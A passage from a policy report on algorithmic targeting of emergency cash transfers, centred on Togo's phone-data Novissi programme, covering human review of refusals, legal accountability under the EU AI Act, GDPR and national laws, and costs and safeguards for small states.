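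Most studies of oversight give people artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study real workplaces, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). This limits what the evidence can show about caseworkers. Volunteers in online experiments have less training than caseworkers, but also fewer cases and no pressure to please a manager.

People tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants judged criminal defendants with or without a risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that agencies only use systems that are usually right, which makes the remaining errors hard to spot. In Togo's phone-based targeting,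 however, errors were common, since about 22% of the people the model refused were among the poorest 29%. Reviewers would still have had trouble spotting them, because a wrong refusal looks just like a correct one in the phone records.

Reviewers also need time, but they often have tight schedules and many cases, as Green writes in *Green* (2025, in Hindi). People can find errors when they have the time and their task is to look for them. Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. After the accusations had gone out, the state reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings, and Blake reports that 93% turned out not to involve fraud.

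People and algorithms can work well together when reviewers have better information. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases at a US child protection agency. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a random set of cases, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. Children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

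The teams had the caller's account of what was wrong as well as the score, and they did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to facts it didn't include, such as a recent change in the family. The trial compared teams with and without a score, so it is good evidence that a score can help people. It is weaker evidence that people improved on the score, because Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, since letting it decide was neither legal nor practical. One of the tool's developers also co-leads the research programme that the study belongs to.

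An official who reviewed a Novissi refusal using only the phone data would have had none of these teams' advantages. South Africa's tribunal is in a similar position. The second premise holds in a cash programme only if the agency gives reviewers new evidence, such as a phone call with the applicant, a home visit or a statement from a neighbour.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overruling a system should not hurt the careers of staff whose managers measure how fast they work. SNAP also gives caseworkers a reason to heed a system's warnings, because paying the wrong family raises the state's error rate and wrongly refusing a family does not. But officials don't always defer. The same book cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

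Letting officials overrule the model helps only if they do it accurately. Suppose they review 1,000 refusals from rural Novissi, of which about 220 wrongly exclude people in the poorest group. If they reverse half of the wrong refusals but also a fifth of the correct ones, they will approve 110 people from the poorest group and 156 others. Only 41% of the new payments would go to the poorest group, compared with 47% of the payments the model approved. To match the model while still catching half of the wrong refusals, the officials could reverse no more than about 16% of the correct ones.

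The Dutch housing benefit system gives officials a narrower and more useful role. The Netherlands Court of Audit explains that the computer automatically pays applicants who clearly meet the conditions and an official decides all other cases, so the computer can't refuse anyone on its own. In rural Novissi, this would have meant reviewing about 109,500 refusals. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would have kept 20 officials busy for a year, or about 240 for a month. Sending officials only the applicants near the cut-off and those the model couldn't score would reduce the work.

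Someone also has to monitor the system's overall results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes staff who oversee individual decisions from those who check at group level that the system works adequately.

An agency can test its reviewers as well as its model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Managers could also mix such cases into the ordinary queue and count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct refusals they reverse. Managers can find suitable cases in the survey conducted after payment, because its interviewers have already measured how poor the refused families are.

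## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

To challenge a refusal, an applicant has to know which organisation to challenge. Emergency programmes often divide the work of choosing recipients among a ministry, a charity, researchers and phone companies, and an applicant may deal with only one of them. Data protection and AI laws give people some rights against these organisations, but the strongest of these laws don't apply in many of the countries where emergency programmes run.

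### Who shaped a refusal in Novissi

At least five organisations shaped each refusal in Novissi's rural phase, judging by what Aiken and colleagues report about the division of work:

| Organisation | What it decided or supplied | Could a refused applicant reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Togo's government | The 100 cantons, the voter card rule, and the aim of paying the poorest phone users | In principle, because it ran the programme and Togolese courts can hear claims against it |
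| GiveDirectly | Partnership and funding for the rural expansion | Perhaps, but it could not change the government's rules alone |
| University researchers | The measure of poverty, the phone features and the model | No, because applicants had no dealings with them |
| Togocom and Moov, the phone operators | The call records, and the mobile money accounts that received the payments | Yes, as customers, but the operators did not decide who qualified |
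| The national statistics institute | The surveys that trained the model | No, because it held no applications |

Others also contributed to the targeting. The government settled on 100 cantons to focus on the poorest places without favouring particular regions too heavily. The satellite map used to rank the cantons came from a public dataset that Joshua Blumenstock, one of the Novissi researchers, had created with other colleagues.

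Lenders can also shape a system through loan conditions. Jordan's Takaful is the clearest example among the main cases. An OECD incident database entry, *Flawed AI Algorithm in Jordan's Welfare Program Excludes Needy from Aid*, describes the World Bank as the funder of the algorithm that Human Rights Watch criticised. The National Aid Fund, however, decides who gets paid.

Suppose Novissi refused aid to a poor farmer because his brother had made most of the calls on the farmer's phone, even though everyone involved did their job. The operator kept accurate records, the researchers' model scored them as designed, the ministry followed the ranking, and GiveDirectly helped to pay the people on the list.

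### One responsible body or duties for each

Political scientists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. One answer is to make a single public body responsible for every refusal, whoever built the system. The applicant then has one body to write to, and that body can't blame a contractor. But it may be unable to correct an error in a model it can't run or in records it doesn't hold.

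The other answer gives each organisation its own duties. The EU's AI Act does this by distinguishing a system's provider from its deployer. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. Data protection laws make a similar distinction between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions.

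Dividing the duties assigns each task to the organisation with the relevant knowledge, but every organisation can fulfil its own duty without anyone reconsidering a decision to refuse someone aid. One organisation can also be both provider and deployer. Novissi ran under the Togolese government's name, so the government would probably have been both under the AI Act's definitions, although researchers in the United States built the model.

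A single responsible body is clearly better for the farmer, who can't be expected to work out whether his problem lies in the call records, the model or the rule. The ministry still needs enforceable contracts with the operator and the researchers, because otherwise it would be responsible for errors it couldn't correct. The operator should have to check disputed records within days, for example, and the researchers should have to hand over a model that the ministry can rerun.

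### Which programmes the laws reach

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in its Annex III, including systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), also names public benefits as a sensitive area. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits fully automated decisions. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act closely resembles it.

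Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. Togo adopted its data protection law, *Loi n° 2019-014 relative à la protection des données à caractère personnel* (Journal officiel de la République togolaise), in October 2019, about five months before it launched Novissi.

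| | Whom it binds | Emergencies | Charities | Simple rules written by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers in the EU, and others whose output people use there | Some checks can wait | Covered when acting for a public authority | Mostly outside |
| GDPR | Organisations in the EU, and some that serve or monitor people there | No exemption from Article 22 | Covered | Covered |
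| South Africa, section 71 | Public and private bodies | The regulator can grant exemptions | Covered | Unclear |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | No general exemption | Outside | Covered |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Agencies can waive practices | Outside | Mostly outside |
| Togo's law | The state and private bodies handling data in Togo | No general exemption | Covered | Covered, but the limit on automated decisions applies only to profiles |

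The last column matters most for South Africa's grant. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a European ministry copied the grant's bank check, the check would probably fall outside the AI Act, even though it can refuse as many people as a trained model can. The GDPR would still apply, because Article 22 covers any fully automated decision with a serious effect. A twelve-item proxy means test is a borderline case under the AI Act, since its weights come from data but the calculation is simple addition.

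The EU's AI Act excludes more aid programmes because of where they operate than because of the technology they use. It covers organisations outside the EU only if people use the system's output in the EU, so it would not have protected a Togolese applicant who was refused aid. The Act might apply to a charity based in France that ran a similar model for Togo's government, because it also covers deployers established in the EU. There is no known ruling on such a case.

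The federal rules on AI in Canada and the US do not bind provinces or states. They leave out ordinary social assistance, which Canadian provinces run, and SNAP, the food aid programme that US states run. They do cover emergency payments that a federal agency makes itself, such as US disaster aid.

### The EU's new dates

The AI Act's main duties for benefit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers systems that control access to essential services. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

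Systems already in use have longer to comply. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that introduces a poverty score in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would have nearly three years before the duties applied.

The start date of Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments leave other dates unchanged. On that reading, the right already applies.

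But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a ministry could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. For a new system, the applicant has the better argument, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public. For an older system, the ministry could also rely on the 2030 deadline, because the transitional rule covers the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter.

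### Notice and reasons

The table compares what the six sets of rules offer before and after a refusal. For the AI Act, it shows the position once all the duties apply.

| | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Prior assessment | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Staff must oversee the system, but there is no right to a new decision | Yes | Providers of benefit systems assess themselves; regulators can investigate |
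| GDPR | Yes | How the system used the person's data | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, if the risk is high | Regulators can investigate |
| South Africa | Yes, about data use | Yes, mainly under general administrative law | A chance to object, in some cases | Yes, under regulations | The regulator can investigate |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | For high-impact decisions | Yes, published | Peer review, except at the lowest level |
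| United States | Not a minimum practice | Not a minimum practice | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | No, only a reviewer inside the agency |
| Togo | Yes, with gaps | Yes, on written request | An official must take part if the refusal rests on a profile | Permission for some uses | The data authority can inspect software |

The right to be informed under Togo's law is weaker than it looks. An organisation that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned must inform that person when it records the data, or at the latest when it first passes them on. This duty could have been very demanding for Novissi, whose model scored the users of millions of phone numbers, most of whom never applied. But the article that sets out the duty refers, apparently by mistake, to the list of information required for software that reads a user's device instead of the general list. The law also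 exempts data use that serves an important economic or financial interest of the state, including its budget.

The law is clearer on the right to reasons. Anyone in Togo who proves their identity can write to an organisation to ask for the information they need to understand and contest its use of their data. They can also have false records corrected free of charge. The organisation must show within a month that it has made the correction, and it bears the burden of proof in any dispute. These rights would help a man whose voter record named the wrong canton, but they would do little for a farmer with accurate records and a wrong score.

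The leading European case on the right to an explanation of an automated decision concerns a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula alone isn't enough, but the court suggested that an organisation could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For an aid score based on phone data, that might mean telling a rejected farmer that he would have qualified if most of his calls had come from another prefecture.

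Under the same judgment, an organisation that considers its formula a trade secret must still give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Jordanian fund's explanation that its weights are for internal purposes would be a weak defence under this rule.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. Article 86 should still help in the common situation where an official sees a system's score and makes the final decision. That decision may not count as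 fully automated under the GDPR, but Article 86 would cover it.

South Africans can also request written reasons from any public body under the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act. They have 90 days to ask, and the body then has 90 days to reply. This right covers decisions by SASSA, the agency that runs the grant, but the grant is paid monthly, so an applicant could wait through three payment dates for an explanation of one refusal.

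### Human review

The GDPR, section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, and Togo's law all restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Whether these restrictions help an applicant who was refused aid depends on each law's wording.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can pass a law allowing such decisions if the law contains suitable safeguards. Agencies could once avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer recommended. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it to decide about a person. Angela Maria Noguera describes the case in a short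 introduction to the judgment.

The ruling also bears on the problem of many hands. The court was worried that people would otherwise be left without protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency that calculated it hadn't refused them. An aid ministry and its modellers could be in the same position. The ruling's scope is still uncertain. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that an Austrian dispute over an online retailer's risk scoring was on its way to the same court.

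Togo's Article 27 is better designed for aid in one respect. It prohibits decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing that profiles a person or assesses their personality, but decisions that grant what the person asked for don't count as fully automated. A programme may therefore pay people automatically, but an official has to take part in each refusal, much as in the Dutch housing benefit system.

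On its face, this rule would have covered the refusals in rural Novissi, where a score built from people's phone use determined who was paid. The government's best defence would have been that nobody was legally entitled to the money, so a refusal had no legal effects. The GDPR addresses this defence by also covering decisions that affect people in a similarly significant way, but Togo's law has no such phrase.

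Section 71 of the South African law applies to automated processing "intended to provide a profile" of a person, for example of their creditworthiness, location or conduct. SASSA could say that adding up a month's deposits doesn't profile anyone. It could also rely on an exception for decisions under a law that specifies appropriate safeguards, and cite the grant's appeals as the safeguard. That argument is weak while appellants can't submit new evidence. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the checks fail to capture how informal workers live.

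Canada's directive requires departments to rate each system from level I to level IV by its likely effects on people, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The US memorandum requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Neither document requires the reviewer to collect new evidence, although new evidence is what makes review useful in a cash programme.

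### Assessment before launch and outside audit

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it will have to assess how the system could affect people's rights. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how the body will use the system, including how long and how often, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the national regulator.

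The article doesn't require anyone to measure the exclusion error rate. A ministry could write that poor women without phones are at risk, promise a complaints line, and never count how many of them it missed. The requirement to identify affected groups would still have been useful in Togo, because it would have drawn attention to women without phones before registration opened.

The requirement is slightly looser in emergencies. For exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, a regulator can allow a high-risk system to be used before its technical checks are complete. In that case, the public body may not have to notify the regulator of its rights assessment, but it must still carry one out. It can also reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, so a government that expects floods could prepare most of the assessment in advance.

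Canada requires more openness. Departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before a system goes live, and publish the results. US agencies must also assess high-impact AI before using it, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice that would seriously obstruct critical operations, and may be tempted to do so after a hurricane.

Togo relies on permission instead of a written assessment. An organisation needs authorisation from the data protection authority to use a national identification number, to link certain files, or to process data for public-interest purposes such as research. It also has to inform the authority before it sends personal data abroad, and the authority gives an opinion. This rule was relevant to Novissi, whose call records went to secure servers at an American university. However, a request for authorisation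 counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer in time. In another apparent drafting error, the article on exemptions frees all the processing "mentioned in Article 2" from these formalities. Article 2 covers nearly everything the law regulates, and the drafters probably meant Article 3.

None of the six rules requires an audit that would count wrongful refusals by surveying people the programme did not pay. Under the AI Act, providers of benefit systems check their own compliance without an outside inspector. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents about a system through the national regulator, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. Togo's authority has a stronger power on paper, because its staff may examine software and data and bring in outside experts, so it could have tested Novissi's model directly.

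### Where the rules have been enforced

The AI Act's duties on benefit systems don't apply until December 2027. Regulators have already used data protection law against a welfare agency, though not over emergency aid. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the national tax administration €2.75 million for using the nationality of childcare benefit claimants in unlawful and discriminatory ways. Among other things, it had used nationality in a system that flagged applications as risky.

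Togo's law provides for fines of up to 100 million CFA francs, or about $180,000. The authority can also suspend a data system for three months in an emergency. It can impose daily penalties on a company but not on the state. Its independence is open to question, because the president of Togo picks three of its ten board members and appoints its head, and a government representative attends every meeting but can't vote.

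The more basic problem is that Togo had yet to set up the authority, according to Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic*, a country profile that was online in April 2024. So in 2020 Togo apparently had no regulator to authorise Novissi's use of phone records or hear a complaint about it. There is no public record of a penalty or correction under Togo's law over Novissi, or of anyone enforcing section 71 against South Africa's grant.

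Canada's directive and the US memorandum are instructions from the centre of government to its own departments. A department that ignores them may have to answer to the centre, but neither document gives a refused applicant a new right to sue. Applicants in both countries have to rely on older administrative and constitutional law.

That older law has achieved more than the new rules on AI. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the formula Idaho used to set budgets for disabled people was so unreliable that it violated their right to due process. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to detect welfare fraud, because it breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The South African High Court relied on the constitutional right to social assistance when it ruled against the grant's checks, although that judgment is under appeal. But the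 Idaho claimants waited four years for their ruling, and Novissi's rural phase would have ended long before a case that slow was decided.

### Lenders, UN agencies and the Red Cross

Where national law is weak, an applicant might turn to the international bodies that fund a programme. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework requires governments that borrow for investment projects to assess social risks and run a complaints process. In 2025, Jordan's National Aid Fund published a stakeholder plan of the type the framework calls for. None of the framework's ten standards deals specifically with algorithmic decisions, so a borrower can comply without measuring how many poor families its formula excludes.

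People who think a Bank-funded project has harmed them can complain to the Bank's Grievance Redress Service, which passes complaints to the project's managers and follows up. They can also go to the Inspection Panel, an independent body that investigates whether the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel accepts requests only from two or more affected people. Fatima, the Jordanian woman whose foreign husband and children the Fund didn't count, would have had to find at least one other person in her position and argue that the Bank, not just the Fund, had failed. If she had won, the Bank's management would have had to propose a remedy to its board, but the Panel could not have ordered Jordan to pay her. No published Panel investigation is known to concern someone refused aid because of a poverty score.

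The UN has made similar promises without an outside body to enforce them. Its agencies adopted common principles on personal data in 2018 and on the ethical use of AI in 2022. Under the AI principles, people should know when an algorithm has influenced a decision about their benefits and should have access to the reasons. In its data protection handbook, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises aid workers to assess the risks before using people's data and warns that consent means little when people depend on the aid. The committee also has an independent commission for complaints about how it handles personal data. A successful complaint can change what happens to the data but does not change who receives cash.

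If a UN agency ignores its principles, an applicant it has refused usually can't sue. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. In return, the UN must provide another way to settle private disputes. Haitians who sued over the cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers had brought to their country argued that the UN had broken this obligation and so lost its immunity. A US appeals court rejected the argument in 2016. A woman whom the World Food Programme leaves off an aid list would face the same immunity with a much smaller claim.

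Ordinary charities such as GiveDirectly have no general legal immunity, and Togo's data protection law applies to them as it does to the government. An applicant could use that law to see or correct their data. Claiming the money is harder, because a charity rarely has a legal duty to give money to a particular person.

How an applicant can challenge a decision therefore depends heavily on who makes the final decision. If a government adopts a UN agency's list of recipients, the applicant can still challenge the government. If the agency chooses and pays recipients itself, the only complaints process may be the agency's own. Donors could change this by requiring the agency, in their funding agreements, to name an independent reviewer and set aside money for people whose complaints succeed.

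## What states with few officials can run

Data protection and AI laws impose duties that require staff, which small states often lack. The World Bank generally counts a country as small if it has about 1.5 million people or fewer, which includes most island states in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Togo, with about 8 million, is too large to qualify, but it had the same shortage of staff and data when it launched Novissi. It spent 0.56% of GDP on safety nets, compared with an average of 1.4% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Togo Social Assistance Transformation for Resilience Program* (2023). The same loan document rates the risk from Togo's limited institutional capacity as substantial.

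### Why screening costs more in a small population

A poverty model is trained on a survey, and the size of that survey depends on how accurate the model has to be and hardly at all on how many people it will score. In the Bangladesh programme, the phone model's survey cost $46,600. The proxy means test had fixed costs of $52,900, which covered the same survey plus interviewers' training and equipment, and it cost a further $1.25 per household.

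Two other methods don't need a training survey. Village meetings cost $19,300 plus $2.33 per household. A ten-question scorecard can use the weights from one that a research organisation had already built from Bangladesh's national survey. It would cost $6,300 for the interviewers' training and equipment, plus $1.25 per visit. The table applies these prices to populations of different sizes.

| Households screened | Phone model | Proxy means test | Village meetings | Ten-question scorecard |
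|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $9.32 | $11.83 | $6.19 | $2.51 |
| 20,000 | $2.33 | $3.90 | $3.30 | $1.57 |
| 200,000 | $0.23 | $1.51 | $2.43 | $1.28 |

A model would be pointless for a population of 5,000 households, because a survey the size of the Bangladesh one, which interviewed 5,006, would measure every household's consumption directly.

With 20,000 households, the scorecard is cheaper than the phone model and probably more accurate. Aiken and colleagues found that the scorecard identified 42% of the poorest households in Bangladesh, compared with 32% for the phone model and 52% for the proxy means test. The phone model becomes cheaper above about 32,000 households, or above about 10,000 if each visit costs $4.00.

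The Bangladesh survey was also unusually cheap. Aiken and colleagues note that national consumption surveys usually cost from $200,000 to more than $4 million. At $200,000, the phone model would cost $10 per household in a state with 20,000 households and $1 in one with 200,000. A government can't spread this cost over many years, because old data make the scores less accurate. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age.

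Audits also need almost as large a sample in a small state as in a large country. To measure an exclusion error rate near 50% to within five points, auditors need to sample about 385 poor households in a large country and about 360 in a state of 20,000 households where 29% are poor.

### Borrowed models, similar households and few phone companies

A small state can't avoid the cost of a survey by using a model trained on its neighbour's phone data. In their slides on the Bangladesh study, Aiken and colleagues warn that a model trained in one country does not work in another. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), an account of the programme by Togo's government and the World Bank, reports that free satellite estimates of wealth exist for more than 135 countries. But each estimate covers a square about 2.4 km across, so it can't distinguish between households in the same square.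 An island of 300 square kilometres has only about 52 such squares.

Households in a small area may also have similar living standards, which makes them harder to rank. When Aiken and colleagues simulated programmes limited to the poorest households in their Bangladesh sample, accuracy was low, and it improved as they added better-off households. Phone data could still be better than the alternatives. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found the phone model's advantage was greatest where people differed little in other respects, such as where they lived.

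Many small states have only one or two phone operators, so the government has fewer companies to persuade to share their records. But if one refuses, the government may have to give up on the model. Removing names from the records also protects people less in a small state. If only one person in a village regularly calls New Zealand, the neighbours can guess whose record it is.

The researchers in Bangladesh reduced this risk by sending the operators a program that computed the phone features. The operators' staff ran it and combined the results with coded survey answers, and the researchers never saw the raw call records. A small state could copy this arrangement if its operator has someone who can run the program.

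### What Togo's government ran, and what it borrowed

Togo's ministry of the digital economy designed Novissi in ten days. The first phase used no trained model. The ministry matched applicants to the voter roll and paid those who lived in a listed area and had one of 2,328 informal occupations. It paid 819,972 people a total of $23.9 million this way. The system had problems, including overload in the first three days, but officials held all the data they needed and could check any decision themselves.

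The rural phase took four months to prepare, from the first planning meeting in July 2020 to the launch in November. In April 2021, it expanded from 100 cantons to 200. In total, it paid 138,531 people about $10 million, so the simple rule reached about six times as many people as the model.

The ministry depended on university researchers for the model. The researchers held the call records under agreements with the two phone operators and didn't pass them to the government. They gave the ministry a ranking of cantons and a list of phone numbers whose users the model predicted were living on less than $1.25 a day. This protected people's privacy, but an official who looked up a refused applicant could see only that the number was not on the list. When the programme expanded, the researchers ran another phone survey and retrained the model, so the ministry was still relying on them five months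 after the launch.

Novissi had a free phone line for complaints. According to Lawson and colleagues, applicants who didn't qualify got no message, because they might become eligible later. If they rang to ask, an operator told them the programme could still consider them. The researchers who interviewed Togolese villagers about privacy reported instead that Novissi texted these applicants that they were not eligible at this time. Practice may have varied, but neither account describes the programme giving a reason.

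Women made up 52% of rural recipients in the ministry's payment records, but the researchers' phone survey suggested that they were only 21% of the people the model selected. The survey may have counted whoever used the phone most, while the ministry recorded the sex of the person whose voter card was registered. Women also received 17% more than men, so some couples may have chosen to register the wife. Shared phones and spare SIM cards therefore probably helped many more women get aid than the survey suggests, although the model may have scored some of them on a relative's calls.

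### What Togo's auditors found

Togo's Court of Auditors reported on the country's pandemic fund in January 2023, 17 months after Novissi's last payments. According to Africanews' *Togo in uproar* (2023), the fund spent 108 billion CFA francs (€165 million) in 2020, and the court found that some cash transfers had gone to ineligible people. The court also found no trace of an order for 31,500 tonnes of rice that had cost €13 million.

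The opposition politician Nathaniel Olympio put the irregularities in Togo's COVID-19 fund at 39.4 billion francs, or 21% of its 183.5 billion, in a post quoted in Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023). If all the irregularities were in the 108 billion spent in 2020, they would make up 36% of that spending. The government replied that the court had found no embezzlement or fraud, and that extreme urgency could lead to ineligible spending, according to Africanews' *Togo's COVID-19 fund scandal* (2023).

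These reports don't name Novissi, but the cash transfers probably included its first phase, which the government funded from a national solidarity fund and a French grant. GiveDirectly financed the rural phase, so an audit of the public fund probably didn't cover the payments that depended on the phone model. A donor that pays for an algorithm can leave it outside the national audit without intending to, unless the funding agreement gives the court access.

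The press accounts also mention only people who were wrongly paid. Novissi's decree called for public access to the fund's records, according to the International Budget Partnership's *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap*, but payment records don't include people who received nothing.

### What Togo has built since

The government planned to make Novissi's platform part of its permanent safety net, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021). The 2023 loan supports a much larger system, consisting mainly of a social registry, a digital identity for everyone in the country, and a cash programme meant to reach 440,000 households over several years. Another 250,000 households would get one-off help after a shock.

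The registry should make the government less dependent on outside researchers, because officials will hold the households' answers themselves. It also creates new ways to exclude people. The World Bank expects it to combine those answers with government records and "other non-traditional data sources", so a family could miss out because of a wrong answer, an old record or a poor prediction. People without the new identity may also have trouble getting paid. Togo First's *Togo expands biometric identification drive to Plateaux Region* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the identification agency was still preparing to enrol people in parts of western Togo, and that one official said many citizens had no recognised proof of identity.

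The loan agreement requires the agencies involved to strengthen and publicise their complaints process within three months of the loan taking effect. The agreement's summary doesn't specify a deadline for answering complaints or a right to submit new evidence, and leaves the content of the process to the Bank's approval. Officials have since held a workshop on handling complaints, before identity enrolment began in Zio, near the capital, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *Togo/Biometric identification* (2026). The workshop alone does not give people a working way to appeal.

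The cash programme appears to have started. The Point's *Social Security* (2025), an opinion piece praising Togo's president, mentions the recent launch of a large cash transfer scheme but gives no error rates. The new methods have outlasted the pandemic. The World Bank's *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data is Scarce* (2024) reviews a later programme in Lomé alongside the emergency programmes in Togo, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

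### Storm payments in Fiji, Tonga and Dominica

Three small island states have paid emergency cash after storms by building on benefits they already ran. There is no public evidence that any of them used machine learning.

After Cyclone Winston in 2016, Fiji, a country of about 900,000 people, gave extra money to people already on its welfare schemes. The government had chosen families for its main poverty benefit with a proxy means test, so a statistical formula adopted earlier for a different purpose helped decide who got storm relief. A family the formula had rejected got no extra money through that scheme, even if the cyclone had destroyed its house.

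After Cyclone Gita in 2018, Tonga, which has about 100,000 people, made extra payments to elderly people and people with disabilities who were already receiving benefits. Age is easy to prove, so officials can settle most disputes about it with a document. But the rule excludes a young family that has lost its crops.

After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, worked with UNICEF and the World Food Programme to pay people already on public assistance and other households that the hurricane had hit hard. Local officials and village councils helped find these additional households. This took more work than topping up payments to an existing list, but it meant that people whom the hurricane had made poor could also get aid.

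None of these programmes has a known public count of complaints or wrongful refusals. They are good evidence that a small administration can pay people without a new model, but they don't show how many people in need they missed.

### Paying everyone, a simple rule or a model

Suppose a storm hits an area with 5,000 households and the government has $500,000. It can pay everyone, or it can use a scorecard or a phone model to pay half of them. At the Bangladesh prices, the choices are:

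| | Screening cost | Households paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the area | $0 | 5,000 | $100 |
| Ten-question scorecard | $12,550 | 2,500 | $195 |
| Phone model | $46,600 | 2,500 | $181 |

Paying everyone in the area is the easiest option to run and to challenge. Officials only need to establish whether a family lived there, which a neighbour or village leader can confirm. Some money goes to people who could have managed without it, and a family just outside the boundary gets nothing. It works best when the damage is severe and local. It works badly in a drought or pandemic that affects the whole country, because the payments become very small.

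A simple published rule costs more to run but makes each payment larger. Officials can explain it on the radio and recompute any result by hand. The choice of rule matters a great deal, though. In the Togo simulations, Novissi's occupation rule and a rule that paid farm workers first produced very different results. Nobody has tried the farm-worker rule in a real programme.

A small state with 200,000 households might be able to afford a model based on phone data, but it would still need cooperation from mobile operators, someone who can rerun the model and several months to prepare. J-PAL concludes that phone-based targeting should not replace traditional methods when a government has the data and time to use them.

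Most small states should probably pay everyone in the worst-hit area first, then use a published rule to choose who gets longer support. Fiji, Tonga and Dominica have tried parts of this plan, but no study has compared the three options in a small state.

### A minimum set of safeguards

Any programme that refuses people needs a few basic protections. To estimate their cost, suppose that 20,000 households apply for a share of $1 million, that the government pays 6,000 and refuses 14,000, and that an official costs $600 a month. The salary, the advertising budget and the numbers of calls and appeals are invented, so a government should replace them with its own figures.

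| Safeguard | Staff | Cost | Tried or recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named office responsible for every refusal | One official for three months | $1,800 | Partly tried: a single ministry ran Novissi |
| A notice by radio and text before applications open | The same official | $5,000 | Partly tried: Novissi advertised on about 30 radio stations in seven languages, but the model's details came out later |
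| A phone line that can give the reason for a refusal | 2.6 months of one official's time | $1,600 | Partly tried: Novissi's line could not explain the scores |
| Appeals with new evidence, decided within a month | Six officials for a month | $3,700 | Recommended: a South African court ordered that appeals accept new evidence, but the state has appealed |
| A survey that includes refused households | Four interviewers for about a month | $4,900 to $24,500 | Recommended: none of the main programmes has published one |

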